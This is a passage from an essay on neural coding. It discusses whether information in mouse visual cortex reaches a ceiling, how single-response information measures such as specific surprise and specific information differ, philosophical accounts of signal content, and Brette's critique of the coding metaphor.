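If 95 per cent of the ceiling takes 48,000 neurons, though, an average recording of 329 neurons reaches only about 12 per cent of it, and the rest of the curve is extrapolated. Kafashan and colleagues also compared their model with one that had no ceiling, in which information grows in strict proportion to N. But information could grow more slowly than that and still never level off, for instance as the square root of N. The straight plots are evidence against square-root growth from the first neuron onward, but not against a change to a different pattern of growth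 in larger populations. Kafashan and colleagues think it unlikely that growth picks up again beyond the range they recorded, but say that only a recording of every neuron in the population could rule this out.

### Neurons that outperform the mouse

Stringer and colleagues measured how finely V1 distinguishes tilts. Each mouse saw gratings at random tilts between 43 and 47 degrees, with about 1,000 trials per degree. The researchers fitted a linear decoder to some trials and used it to classify the tilts in others as above or below 45 degrees. The threshold, the difference at which the decoder was right 75 per cent of the time, was 0.35 degrees in V1 and 0.37 degrees in higher visual areas. In another laboratory's behavioural experiment, mice could tell tilts apart only when they differed by about 29 degrees.

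The size of this gap depends on the behavioural experiment. Kafashan and colleagues list thresholds of 6.6 degrees, 10 to 20 degrees and 30 to 40 degrees from three studies with different stimuli. But even the lowest is nearly twenty times the neural threshold.

One might suppose that a mouse, learning one trial at a time, could never find good enough weights for so many neurons. The Stringer team tested this with a simple learning rule that adjusts the weights after each error and needs no memory of earlier trials. On the fine discrimination it reached 83 per cent correct, against 85 per cent for the best linear decoder. They conclude that the mice's performance is limited by how later stages read V1, rather than by noise in V1 itself. (Whether a mouse uses such fine information at all is a separate question.)

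Rumyantsev and colleagues came to nearly the opposite view. In five more mice, they tilted the gratings only 6 degrees to either side of vertical and estimated a ceiling on d′ of about 2.5. At that ceiling, two gratings would be just distinguishable if they were 4.8 degrees apart. This is close to the threshold predicted from behavioural tests of the finest stripes mice can see, so Rumyantsev and colleagues suggest that noise in visual cortex plays an important part in limiting perception.

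Marius Pachitariu, a co-author of the Stringer study, suspects that the conflicting studies recorded from smaller populations, according to Janelia, the research institute where he works. Population size can't easily explain the whole difference. A threshold of 0.35 degrees implies a typical error of about 0.52 degrees, compared with 4.8 degrees at the other team's ceiling. That corresponds to more than eighty times as much information, whereas twenty times as many independent neurons would carry only twenty times as much. The studies also differed in their gratings, number of trials and decoding method.

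### Measurement and extrapolation

Kafashan and colleagues read an early version of the Stringer study as evidence that information levels off. Moosavi and colleagues count the study among those that reported bounded information, but they also write that it showed no apparent saturation up to the number of neurons recorded.

The second description fits the measurements, because the neural threshold kept falling as the team added neurons. The published abstract mentions no ceiling either. The bound comes from a formula that the team fitted to the decoder's performance. Moosavi and colleagues give the formula as c₁ + c₂/N, where c₁ is the error that would remain with infinitely many neurons, so a positive c₁ implies a ceiling. In the early version, the team estimated the remaining threshold at about 0.1 degrees, which would require roughly twelve times as much information as the measured threshold.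 Moosavi and colleagues call such bounds conservative estimates and note that the Stringer team expected this.

A curve with a ceiling can easily fit data that never level off. The table compares information that grows as the square root of N with a curve that has a ceiling of 212, both in arbitrary units. I chose the second curve to match the first at 5,000 and 20,000 neurons.

| Number of neurons | Growth as √N | Growth toward a ceiling of 212 |
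|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 71 | 71 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 106 |
| 20,000 | 141 | 141 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 193 |
| 500,000 | 707 | 208 |

Between 5,000 and 20,000 neurons, the two curves differ by at most about 6 per cent. At 500,000, which is within the range of estimates for the whole of V1, one is more than three times the other. Smaller samples would distinguish these two, since the square-root curve is more than twice as high at 500 neurons. But the general formula for differential correlations, I₀/(1 + εI₀), is more flexible because, as Moosavi and colleagues point out, I₀ may be any increasing function without a limit, and nobody knows ε in advance. A good fit to this formula over a limited range therefore doesn't show that information has a ceiling.

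### Separating the noise into patterns

Moosavi and colleagues instead split the information into contributions from different patterns of noise. The covariance matrix of N neurons has N characteristic patterns of joint fluctuation, its eigenvectors, which are uncorrelated with one another. The variance of pattern i is its eigenvalue, λᵢ. A change of stimulus shifts the average responses along f', and a share of this signal, cos²θᵢ, lies along each pattern. The shares add up to 1, and the linear Fisher information is

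I = Σᵢ |f'|² cos²θᵢ / λᵢ.

The squared length of the signal, |f'|², grows in proportion to N, because each neuron adds its own squared slope. Noise can match this growth only in patterns whose variance also grows in proportion to N.

The pool of neurons with a uniform correlation of 0.12 has one such pattern, in which all the cells rise and fall together. If the signal lies entirely along this pattern and |f'|² equals N, information levels off at about 8. If 1 per cent of the signal instead lies along the other patterns, whose variance stays at 0.88, they add 0.01N/0.88 to the information, which is about 11 for 1,000 neurons and 1,100 for 100,000. Even when most of the signal lies along the noisiest pattern, information levels off only if the share that lies elsewhere shrinks fast enough as the population grows.

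Real noise has no sharp division between one growing pattern and the rest. In the recordings, the eigenvalues fall off gradually from the largest to the smallest. For the larger ones, the fitted relationship is

λᵢ ∝ N / i^(1+α),

where i is the pattern's rank. In a mouse labelled TX42, α was 0.164, so the tenth pattern has about 7 per cent of the variance of the first, and the hundredth about 0.5 per cent. The signal's alignment with each pattern follows another power law,

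cos²θᵢ ∝ λᵢ^γ,

with γ estimated at 1.415. Noisier patterns therefore contain more of the signal, which is bad for coding.

Substituting both relationships into the formula for I makes the powers of N cancel. Pattern i contributes an amount proportional to 1/i^p, where p = (1 + α)(γ − 1). Adding neurons adds further patterns to the list but leaves the earlier contributions as they were, so the information grows roughly like the sum

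1 + 1/2^p + 1/3^p + … + 1/N^p.

This sum approaches a limit if p is greater than 1, and otherwise grows forever. Setting p = 1 and solving for γ gives the critical exponent,

γ_c = (2 + α)/(1 + α),

which is 1.859 for TX42. The estimated γ of 1.415 is well below it. With these values p is 0.483, and the sum grows approximately as N^(1−p), or N^0.517. Ten times as many neurons would then carry about 3.3 times as much information. In all five mice γ was below its critical value.

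### How far the result can be trusted

A limited number of trials distorts these estimates. Large eigenvalues are overestimated and small ones underestimated. Since the information calculation divides by the eigenvalues, underestimating the small ones inflates the result. To correct for this, Moosavi and colleagues guess a set of true eigenvalues, simulate experiments with the same number of trials, and adjust the guess until the simulations reproduce the measured values. They apply a similar procedure to the alignments, then correct for errors in the estimated signal itself.

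After correction, the averages across the five mice were 0.10 for α, 1.26 for γ and 1.91 for the critical exponent, and the results for each mouse still implied that information grows without limit. But the corrected averages imply growth of about N^0.71, so ten times as many neurons would carry about five times as much information. The rate of growth is therefore much less certain than the figure of 0.517 for one mouse suggests.

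Moosavi and colleagues also tested the Rumyantsev team's method on simulated responses whose information had no limit, and it produced a false ceiling. This is probably because five combinations of neurons cannot capture information spread over a great many low-noise patterns. Kafashan and colleagues favour a ceiling, but their results support this explanation. In their recordings, the patterns that accounted for 90 per cent of the noise variance held only 59 per cent of the information, and recovering 90 per cent of the information required 87 per cent of all the patterns.

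The Rumyantsev team had also tested for this kind of error. Their method found no ceiling in simulated data without one, even when they added a large fluctuation common to all the cells. They also found a plateau in the Stringer team's public recordings with a method that didn't reduce the responses to five combinations. But apart from the common fluctuation, the simulated noise was independent between cells, so the simulations lacked the long series of ever smaller patterns that Moosavi and colleagues found in real recordings. A method that finds no false ceiling in such simulations can still find one in data with those patterns.

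The 2026 analysis also extrapolates. The recordings contain about 20,000 neurons, but the estimate of γ comes from samples of 1,000 to 2,500, and the conclusion depends on both power laws continuing to hold in much larger populations.

The way Moosavi and colleagues group the trials raises a further doubt. They compare tilts from 43 to 45 degrees with tilts from 45 to 47, and calculate noise as the departure from each group's average. But the tilts also vary within each group, which moves the population along f'. Treating this variation as noise adds differential correlations, with ε equal to the variance of the tilts within a group, a third of a square degree. Unless the analysis first removes this variation, the calculated information cannot exceed 3 per square degree, however many neurons there are. A fit that predicts unlimited growth would then have failed to detect a limit created by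 the analysis itself. The fitted exponents therefore couldn't rule out a limit, though this wouldn't show that the neurons' own noise imposes one.

### The limit set by the eye

Whichever analysis is right, information about the gratings must eventually stop growing, because the retina has a finite number of noisy cells and their errors carry over to V1. Moosavi and colleagues accept this limit but leave it out of their theory, along with the finite number of neurons in V1. Their "without bound" therefore describes how information would grow if the measured power laws held for ever larger populations.

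Researchers still dispute whether the information comes close to its limit within the few hundred thousand neurons of mouse V1. The retina may supply so much information that V1 runs out of neurons first. Kafashan and colleagues think the information does level off, and they suspect that the main cause is the brain's use of approximations rather than the eye. Many of the problems a brain has to solve are too hard to compute exactly, and approximating the solutions can lose a lot of information.

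### A redundant code in small samples

Both sides agree that the code in V1 is redundant. Kafashan and colleagues found more information in shuffled responses than in real ones, and Moosavi and colleagues estimate that information grows much more slowly than it would if the neurons were independent.

The information is also widely distributed. Kafashan and colleagues looked for a small group of neurons that carries most of it. The best 30 per cent of the recorded neurons for one pair of directions provided 90 per cent of the information about that pair, but only about 55 per cent for a neighbouring pair. When the team chose neurons that were useful across all the directions, they needed about as many as when they picked them at random.

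Even a small sample of neurons carries graded information. In one session, a decoder using a few hundred neurons, a tiny fraction of V1, could have distinguished directions about 15 degrees apart with 80 per cent accuracy. About a third of the neurons in a typical recording showed no appreciable tuning of their own.

The Stringer team's threshold is also relevant to what this information is about. As with the monkey's motion neurons, an inherited error could make it unclear whether V1 represents the tilt of the stripes or the tilt that signals from the eye indicate. Such an error adds its full variance to the error of every unbiased linear decoder, so a decoder with a typical error of about half a degree shows that, for these gratings, the two tilts typically differ by no more than that. This is far smaller than any difference the mice detected in the behavioural experiments, so their choices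 in such tasks would hardly favour one interpretation over the other.

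## One neuron, one response: how much a single state says

Fisher information and mutual information both describe how a neuron or a population behaves over many trials. But each trial produces only one response, and a theory of content has to explain what that response is about. The average can be a poor guide to a single response, because two responses of the same neuron can carry very different amounts of information, and on one common measure some responses carry a negative amount.

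### A spike that makes an observer less certain

Suppose an experimenter shows picture A on 900 trials out of 1,000 and picture B on the other 100. A neuron spikes on 10 per cent of the A trials and 90 per cent of the B trials, so it spikes on 90 trials of each. An observer should give A a probability of 0.9 before looking at the neuron and 0.5 after seeing it spike.

*Probability Mass Exclusions and the Directed Components of Pointwise Mutual Information* (2018) explains such changes by what a response rules out. Once the neuron has spiked, the observer can rule out the 820 trials on which it stays silent. These include 810 of the 900 A trials but only 10 of the 100 B trials, so B makes up a much larger share of the remaining trials.

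Pointwise mutual information compares the probability of one stimulus before and after one response:

i(s;r) = log₂ [P(s|r) / P(s)].

The spike lowers the probability of A from 0.9 to 0.5, which gives −0.85 bits. It raises the probability of B fivefold, which gives +2.32 bits, since each doubling counts as one bit. The spike is therefore evidence against A and stronger evidence for B.

To get a single value for the response, one can average these two numbers, weighting each by how probable its picture is after the spike. The result is the specific surprise,

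Σₛ P(s|r) log₂ [P(s|r) / P(s)],

which here is half of −0.85 plus half of 2.32, or +0.74 bits. Statisticians know this quantity as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior (the probabilities after the response) from the prior (the probabilities before it). It measures how far the response moves the probabilities. It is zero if they stay where they were and positive otherwise.

Specific information measures the drop in uncertainty instead. The uncertainty about the picture is its entropy, H(S) = −Σₛ P(s) log₂ P(s), and the specific information of a response is

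H(S) − H(S|r).

Before the spike the entropy is 0.47 bits, because A is fairly certain. After the spike it is 1 bit, so the specific information is −0.53 bits. This negative value doesn't mean the neuron is faulty. Similarly, a positive test for a rare disease can leave a patient who was confident of being healthy completely unsure, yet the patient still has good reason to take the test seriously.

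| Response | Share of trials | Probability of A afterwards | Pointwise value for A | Pointwise value for B | Specific surprise | Specific information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | 18% | 50% | −0.85 | +2.32 | 0.74 | −0.53 |
| Silence | 82% | 98.8% | +0.13 | −3.04 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Average over trials | | | | | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Both measures average to the mutual information, 0.21 bits, but they rank the responses in opposite orders because the spike changes the probabilities most, while silence leaves the observer most certain.

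### Additivity against invariance

An average of 0.21 bits doesn't determine how much information each response carries. Any weighted mixture of the two measures has the same average, so there are infinitely many possible measures. Researchers have tried to narrow them down by asking what properties a measure of information should have.

One requirement is additivity, meaning that the information from two successive responses should sum to the information from both together. Suppose the experimenter shows the same picture again after the spike, and the neuron stays silent. If the noise on the two showings is independent, the silence takes the probability of A from 0.5 back to 0.9. Together the two responses leave the probability unchanged, so their information should sum to zero. The specific information is −0.53 bits for the spike and +0.53 for the silence, which sum to zero, but the specific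 surprise is 0.74 bits for the spike and 0.53 for the silence, which sum to 1.27.

According to *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010), DeWeese and Meister proved in 1999 that specific information is the only additive measure and that specific surprise is the only one that is never negative. One might also want a measure that is never negative because mutual information never is, but no measure has both properties.

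Kostal and D'Onofrio (2018), in *Coordinate invariance as a fundamental constraint on the form of stimulus-specific information*, try to settle the matter by also requiring that the result not depend on the units of the stimulus or the response. They use a standard model of a nerve fibre in a cat's ear to calculate how informative sounds of different loudness are. For a single sound, the two measures compare the responses to that sound with the neuron's responses overall. The researchers first describe each response by its firing rate, then by one divided by the firing rate. Either number can be calculated from the other, so the switch can't add or remove information.

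But switching from the rate to the inverse rate greatly changes the drop in entropy. Between 40 and 60 decibels, the drop gets steadily smaller as sounds get louder when calculated from the rate, but steadily larger when calculated from the inverse rate. The sound that was least informative becomes roughly the most informative. The entropy of a continuous quantity depends on how widely its values spread on the chosen scale, and taking the inverse squeezes high rates together. The divergence stays the same because it uses the ratio of two probability densities at the same response, and a change of scale affects both equally. Kostal and D'Onofrio prove that, among measures built in a certain way from these probabilities, only the divergence passes the test.

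The two pictures have no scale to stretch, but describing them more finely causes a similar problem. Suppose picture A comes in four equally common versions, and the neuron responds identically to all four. Counting them as separate stimuli raises the entropy before the spike to 2.27 bits and the entropy after it to 2 bits. The spike's specific information changes from −0.53 to +0.27 bits, although neither the neuron nor the pictures have changed. Its specific surprise is still 0.74 bits.

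Blachman (1968) had already found the same conflict in *The amount of information that y gives about X*. Additivity determines one measure, while either non-negativity or independence of coordinates determines another, which he considered more useful. Kostal and D'Onofrio believe their own uniqueness proof is new. They reply to the argument from additivity that the divergence does add up in one important case. If one fixes the stimulus and averages over the responses it evokes, the divergence for two neurons equals the divergence for one plus what the other adds. It fails to add up only when one fixes a series of outcomes, such as the spike followed by silence.

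For a theory of content, a failure of additivity seems easier to accept than dependence on the description. Distance from home is a useful measure even though it isn't additive, since someone who walks a mile out and a mile back ends up where they started. But if specific information determined what a spike carries, the value could change from negative to positive because an investigator drew finer distinctions that made no difference to the neuron. Pointwise mutual information is both additive and independent of coordinates. However, it gives a separate value for each pairing of a stimulus with a response, and some of those values are negative.

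### Which stimulus a neuron encodes best

The same choice arises for stimuli. Stimulus-specific information, or SSI, is the average specific information of the responses that a particular stimulus evokes:

SSI(s) = Σᵣ P(r|s) [H(S) − H(S|r)].

A stimulus has a high SSI if it tends to evoke responses that leave little doubt about what the stimulus was. The table compares SSI with the two measures that Kostal and D'Onofrio applied to sounds.

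| Measure, in bits | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence of its responses from the neuron's overall responses | 0.04 | 1.79 |
| Drop in the entropy of the response | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| SSI | 0.28 | −0.44 |

Each row averages 0.21 bits, weighted by frequency, since A appears nine times as often as B. The neuron encodes B better by the measure in the first row, A better by the one in the last, and both equally well by the one in the middle. B scores higher in the first row because it evokes an unusual pattern of responses. A scores higher on SSI, in the last row, because it usually evokes silence, which leaves hardly any doubt about which stimulus appeared.

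Bezzi's *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus* compares these three measures and a fourth, the mutual information between the response and whether the stimulus was s. The fourth is never negative, but it does not average to the mutual information for the whole set of stimuli. Bezzi's example is a model of a place cell, a neuron in the hippocampus that fires when a rat is in one location. The model cell is silent at five of six positions on a track and fires at about 20 spikes per second, with some variation, at the sixth. The sixth position is the most informative by three of the measures. It can be the least informative by the drop in response entropy, because it is the only position where the cell's response is unpredictable.

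Bezzi concludes that there is no single correct definition and that the choice should depend on the question. Kostal and D'Onofrio disagree. Besides citing invariance, they point out that the divergence shows how mutual information would change if a stimulus became more common. In our example B has by far the larger divergence, so showing it more often raises the mutual information. The maximum is 0.53 bits, reached when the pictures appear equally often, and each picture's divergence is then also 0.53 bits. The divergence is therefore the right measure for someone designing a set of stimuli, but this doesn't show that it is right for every question about a single stimulus.

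The choice of measure matters less for how noise changes which stimuli a neuron encodes best. Neuroscientists usually label a visual neuron by its preferred stimulus, although its tuning curve is flat there. In *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, Butts and Goldman (2006) calculated the stimulus-specific information (SSI) of a model neuron with a bell-shaped tuning curve, assuming that every stimulus was equally common. With little noise, the neuron best encoded stimuli 37 degrees to either side of its preferred one, close to the steepest part of the curve. With four times as much noise, it best encoded the preferred stimulus. Two other measures gave the same shift.

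The shift occurs because a response can be informative in two ways. When noise is low, a moderate firing rate on a steep slope identifies the stimulus precisely, because only a narrow range of stimuli evokes that rate. With more noise, a moderate rate could also come from a weaker response that noise has raised or a stronger one that noise has lowered. A very high rate is less ambiguous, because few stimuli except those near the peak can produce it. Butts and Goldman call these fine and coarse discrimination.

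Real neurons can best encode stimuli either at the peak of their tuning curve or on its slopes. Using measurements from primary visual cortex, Butts and Goldman found that a neuron with an average firing rate best encodes its preferred tilt, while one that fires three times as fast, and is therefore less noisy relative to its signal, encodes tilts on the slopes slightly better. In the cricket, four neurons detect wind direction. One of them alone best encodes directions 67 degrees from its preferred one, but tripling the noise moves the best-encoded direction to the peak. When Butts and Goldman instead measured what this neuron adds to the other three, the shift to the peak took five times the original noise, because pooling neurons averages some of it out. Yarrow, Challis and Seriès (2012), in *Fisher and Shannon Information in Finite Neural Populations*, extended the calculation to as many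 as 256 neurons and again found the best-encoded stimuli on the slopes.

Which part of the curve is best also depends on the task the experimenter sets. If an animal has to choose between two directions 6 degrees apart, the steep parts are best at every noise level that Butts and Goldman tried. If the two directions are opposite, the peak is best. Extra noise or a change of task could therefore change which direction a neuron encodes best, so we shouldn't equate that direction with what the neuron represents.

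### Content as a list of changes

In his 2010 book *Signals*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms defines the content of a signal as the whole list of changes it makes to the probabilities of the possible states of the world. Godfrey-Smith (2012) explains in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* that each entry is the logarithm of the ratio of a state's probability given the signal to its probability without it. These are the pointwise values, so the content of our spike is ⟨−0.85, +2.32⟩ and the content of silence is ⟨+0.13, −3.04⟩. Skyrms measures the amount of information in a signal by the weighted average of its list, which is the specific surprise.

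This account gives graded content to every response that changes any probabilities. It also separates how much information a response carries from what that information is. For example, the earlier neuron fires on 80 per cent of A trials and 20 per cent of B trials, with the pictures equally common. A spike and a silence each have a specific surprise of 0.28 bits, but their contents are ⟨+0.68, −1.32⟩ and ⟨−1.32, +0.68⟩, so the spike favours A as much as the silence favours B.

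*The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information* (Isaac, 2018) defends a broader version. Skyrms distinguishes signals from the states they inform about, whereas Isaac's lists cover every event in a set whose members have stable probabilities. The list for smoke has high values for fire, danger and poor visibility, but a very negative value for a thunderstorm. The closer two events' lists are, the more similar the events are in meaning. Dark clouds and low air pressure, for example, would have close lists. Isaac traces the measure behind each entry to Alan Turing's wartime work on German ciphers, where Turing had to weigh how strongly a string of letters supported one interpretation over another.

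Godfrey-Smith objects that changes in probability are the wrong thing to put on the list. Somebody who learns only that B has become five times as likely still doesn't know whether to bet on it, because that depends on how likely B was before. Learning that the pictures are now equally likely would be enough to act on, without knowing how the probabilities changed. The content of the spike might then be ⟨0.5, 0.5⟩. An awkward consequence is that a forecast of a 50 per cent chance of rain would have a definite content even where the chance is always 50 per cent and the forecast carries no information. Godfrey-Smith thinks there is probably no need to choose between the two kinds of content.

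Isaac thinks there is, and cites an experiment by the language researchers Bullinaria and Levy. They represented each word by a list based on how often other words occur near it, and tested the lists on tasks such as finding synonyms. Lists of changes in probability did better than lists of probabilities, but only after Bullinaria and Levy replaced every negative entry with zero. Without that step, they did worst of all the representations tested. Isaac attributes this to the limited amount of text, which makes negative entries unreliable. He may well be right, but removing the negative entries also removed all evidence against anything, so the experiment supports only part of his theory.

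### Misleading and mistaken responses

A map or a sentence can be wrong, and many philosophers doubt that a state has genuine content unless it can be wrong too. Skyrms derives true-or-false content from his lists by taking a signal to mean that the actual state is one of those it has not ruled out. Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, shows that such content can never be false. It would be false only if the signal occurred in a state that it rules out. But a signal rules out a state only if the state's probability given the signal is zero, and it isn't zero if the signal ever occurs in that state. Vervet monkeys sometimes give their leopard alarm when they see a cheetah. On Skyrms's account, the alarm does not falsely indicate a leopard, because a cheetah is among the possibilities it leaves open. Our spike rules out neither picture, so its true-or-false content is just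 that the picture is A or B.

Skyrms does allow for misinformation, which occurs when a signal lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of some other state. By this standard, a spike on an A trial is misinformation, and so is half of what the neuron signals by spiking. But the standard also counts merely unspecific signals as misinformation. Suppose there are three equally likely states, and a sender uses one signal for both state 1 and state 2. In state 1, the signal raises the probability of state 2 from a third to a half, which Skyrms calls a half-truth. Godfrey-Smith replies that the sender has told the truth in less detail than it could have.

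He suggests measuring how far a signal's content is from the truth as −log₂ of the probability it gives to the actual state. On an A trial the observer starts 0.15 bits from the truth, and a spike increases the distance to 1 bit. Subtracting the new distance from the old gives −0.85 bits, the pointwise value for A. The pointwise value for the actual stimulus is therefore negative on exactly those trials where the response leads away from the truth. The unspecific signal in state 1 passes this test because it brings the receiver 0.58 bits closer to the truth.

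A state can lead away from the truth on one occasion without being mistaken. Isaac argues that if smoke means that fire has become more likely, smoke without fire is not an error, because fire really is more common where there is smoke. The content of the spike on an A trial is likewise accurate, since half of all spikes occur on B trials.

Isaac suggests that genuine error might arise when the probabilities change. If our experimenter starts showing the pictures equally often, a spike now raises the probability of B from 50 to 90 per cent, and its content changes from ⟨−0.85, +2.32⟩ to ⟨−2.32, +0.85⟩. The first spike after the change is mistaken if the old frequencies still determine its content, but accurate if the new ones do. The list doesn't show which frequencies count, and Isaac leaves a full analysis to future work.

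Birch proposes instead that a signal's content depends on the information it would carry under better conditions. He considers evolving populations of senders and receivers, and looks for the nearest stable arrangement in which each state has its own signal. If the alarm would occur only with leopards in that arrangement, it is false when a monkey gives it for a cheetah. This allows signals to be false, though Birch admits that applying the idea to real animals raises serious difficulties. Applying it to a single cell in visual cortex would be harder still because, as Godfrey-Smith notes, it isn't clear whether neurons in brains like ours fit the model of senders and receivers.

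He also points out that probabilities can obscure the most important connection. Suppose an alarm call usually follows a falling branch and only occasionally a leopard, but monkeys keep responding to it because of the leopards. The call may still raise the probability of a falling branch far more than that of a leopard. Nicholas Shea, another philosopher, has raised a similar objection to Skyrms, arguing that content depends on how a system uses a signal as well as on the probabilities.

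## Orientation or contrast: which variable does a population encode?

In the examples with pictures A and B, the experimenter had decided which difference between the stimuli mattered. Real stimuli differ in many ways at once. A bar on a screen has an orientation, a length and a contrast (how much its brightness differs from the background's), and changing any of these can affect how fast a visual neuron fires.

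Suppose a cell with no noise gives two spikes to a vertical high-contrast bar, one to a vertical low-contrast bar or a horizontal high-contrast bar, and none to a horizontal low-contrast bar. A single variable, which we can call the drive, then describes what the cell responds to. A bar gets one point of drive for being vertical and one for having high contrast, and the spike count equals the drive.

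If the experimenter shows only high-contrast bars, the spike count identifies the orientation, so it carries 1 bit about it. If all four bars appear equally often, the count carries only 0.5 bits about orientation, because half the trials produce a single spike, which leaves the orientation as uncertain as before.

| Bars shown, equally often | Bits about orientation | Bits about contrast | Bits about drive |
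|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical and horizontal, both high contrast | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| High and low contrast, both vertical | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All four | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Vertical high and horizontal low | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vertical low and horizontal high | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cell is the same in every row, but an experimenter who chose the first set of bars would call it an orientation cell, and one who chose the second would call it a contrast cell. In the third row, the 1.5 bits exceed the sum of the other two values because knowing either property helps to interpret the count. The count gives half a bit about contrast and, once the contrast is known, a full bit about orientation.

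### What the choice of stimuli leaves out

The same thing happens in real experiments. For instance, an auditory neuron can appear to respond to different frequencies when tested with pure tones than with white noise.

Experimenters can partly check whether their description of the stimuli leaves something out. They estimate the total information in the responses without assuming which properties matter, by taking the entropy of all the responses and subtracting the entropy that remains when one stimulus repeats. Then they compare this total with the information their description captures. For the example cell and all four bars, the total is 1.5 bits. Orientation alone captures a third of that, and adding contrast supplies the rest. But the drive alone also captures all 1.5 bits, so the check can't show which of these two descriptions is right. It also can't detect the effect of a property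 that never varied. With high-contrast bars only, orientation would capture all the information, even though the cell also responds to contrast.

Eliasmith (2005), in *A New Perspective on Representational Problems*, traces the problem to the way neuroscientists and philosophers usually take the observer's perspective, presenting a known stimulus and measuring how probable each response is, P(r|s). An animal has only the response and has to work out which stimulus is likely, P(s|r), which he calls the animal's perspective. The two can give different answers if, for example, an experimenter shows a monkey a face turned by 45 degrees, but poor lighting produces a firing rate that more often goes with 50 degrees. From the observer's perspective, the neuron represents a face at 45 degrees because that was the stimulus, but from the animal's perspective it misrepresents the face as turned by 50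 degrees.

The two perspectives can also make the same neuron look quite different. In H1, a motion-sensitive neuron in the blowfly, the average response to each velocity follows an S-shaped curve, but the best estimate of velocity from each response is close to a straight line. But calculating P(s|r) requires knowing how often each stimulus occurs. Eliasmith thinks the frequencies found in nature would be a good choice, though he admits that experimenters have to guess them.

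### Codes for the experimenter

Romain Brette (2018), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, goes further and rejects neural coding as a basis for theories of the brain. He first argues that when neuroscientists say a neuron encodes an experimental parameter, the code depends on details of the experiment that the spike count does not convey.

His own example, in the blog post *Rate vs. timing (XIV) The neural "code"*, is the common claim that neurons in the primary visual cortex code for orientation. He writes that an experimenter has observed only that the firing rate varies with the orientation of a bar. The experimenter can use the tuning curve to get an orientation from a firing rate, but the animal doesn't know the experimental protocol. It couldn't determine the orientation from the number of spikes alone, because a change of contrast or something that isn't a bar could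 have produced the same number. For the cell with two, one or no spikes, a single spike means "horizontal" to a reader who knows that the contrast is high and "vertical" to one who knows that it is low.

Brette's second argument is that a code is informative only to someone who already knows what it refers to. He points out elsewhere that if something else had caused the same activity, the organism could never discover this by observing the activity. His third argument is that spikes act on other cells and the brain constantly influences its own input, whereas talk of codes suggests a chain in which each stage reads a message from the last.

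The journal published 27 commentaries, which Brette answered in *Neural coding* (2019). Schultz and Gava proposed that the neural code is simply the set of rules that neurons obey. Yet they wouldn't say that spiking cells in the heart encode running speed, although the cells' firing rate depends on it, and Brette asks how the two cases differ. De-Wit and colleagues agreed that researchers too often study what an experimenter could decode, and suggested studying what the brain could decode instead. Brette replies that a decoder turns a signal back into the original message, but the brain doesn't turn spikes back into stimulus properties. Huetz and colleagues pointed out that electrical stimulation of the auditory nerve makes people hear things. Brette takes this to show that neural activity has effects, which he never denied.

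Barack and Jaegle defend codes against the third argument by saying that a circular system can consist of simple links between pairs of elements. Brette answers with the example of three gears that each mesh with the other two. Any two would turn on their own, but all three together are stuck, and studying the pairs would never reveal why.

Two other replies are more relevant to the problem of contrast. The tuning of cells in primary visual cortex changes with the animal's task, and the researchers who reviewed this effect suggested that higher areas can still interpret the cells because those areas set the task. A reader that knows the context can indeed resolve an ambiguous count. Brette asks what happens when several higher areas send different instructions, and how they would coordinate. Lehky and Sereno recommended looking at whole populations and the relations between their responses.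 Brette objects that a list of numbers has no more structure than a single number, and that an observer is needed to notice the relations.

His last reply seems too quick to me. We can add a second cell that responds to horizontal bars the way the first responds to vertical ones.

| Bar | First cell | Second cell | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical, high contrast | 2 | 1 | +1 | 3 |
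| Vertical, low contrast | 1 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Horizontal, high contrast | 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Horizontal, low contrast | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The difference between the counts gives the orientation at either contrast, so a cell that received both signals could respond to orientation without any other information about the experiment. Bars also vary in length and position, and a real population would need enough differently tuned cells to separate all these properties. Experiments can test whether it does by measuring how many cells there are and how they are tuned.

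Using a population does not answer Brette's second argument, because a pair of counts can have an unexpected cause just as a single count can. Eliasmith would answer that animals start life with a rough statistical model of their surroundings, and he cites evidence that infants perceive objects as units at three months. An informational theory of content may not need such a model, since it applies equally to a thermometer, which knows nothing. The second argument therefore weakens the claim that brains decode their own spikes more than it weakens the claim that spikes are about something. The first argument is more serious for theories of content, because it raises the question of which conditions fix the probabilities.

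Brette gives a real example of what can go wrong. For decades, researchers held that certain neurons in the brainstem encode the difference in loudness between the two ears, which many mammals use to locate high-pitched sounds. The neurons' firing rates did vary with this difference, but a few researchers noticed that they also varied with the sound's overall level, its spectrum and the difference in arrival time. The description remained accepted anyway. In 2018, a study found that experimenters had been recording from the wrong cells, and that the neurons that send signals on to other areas behave differently.

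### Units and coordinates

Fisher information can't settle which variable a population depends on most, because larger units raise it, as the brightness example at the start showed. The general rule follows from the chain rule of calculus. If φ is a new coordinate for the variable θ, every tuning curve's slope gets multiplied by dθ/dφ. The slopes appear twice in f'ᵀΣ⁻¹f', while the noise stays as it was, so

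I_φ = I_θ (dθ/dφ)².

Changing from degrees to radians multiplies the information about orientation by about 3,283. This is harmless if the units are stated, because it affects all orientations equally. A nonlinear change of scale can change the information by different amounts at different levels. Suppose a population carries a Fisher information of 1 about contrast θ, measured in percentage points, at every level of contrast. The best unbiased linear estimate then has a typical error of one point everywhere. If φ is the natural logarithm of the contrast, then dθ/dφ = θ, and the information about φ is 100 at a contrast of 10 per cent and 2,500 at 50 per cent. The population is therefore equally informative at both levels when contrast is measured in points, but 25 times more informative at the higher level on the logarithmic scale. Both descriptions are correct, because an error of one point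 is a tenth of the lower contrast and a fiftieth of the higher.

Mutual information doesn't change under a new coordinate, as long as each old value corresponds to exactly one new value, because the change of scale cancels just as it did in the divergence for the cat's nerve fibre. This makes comparisons between variables fair, but we still have to choose which variables to compare. We could describe the four bars by orientation and drive instead of orientation and contrast. Each description identifies every bar, and the first cell's count carries 1.5 bits about either description, so that number gives no reason to prefer contrast over drive as the second property.

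### The strongest dependence

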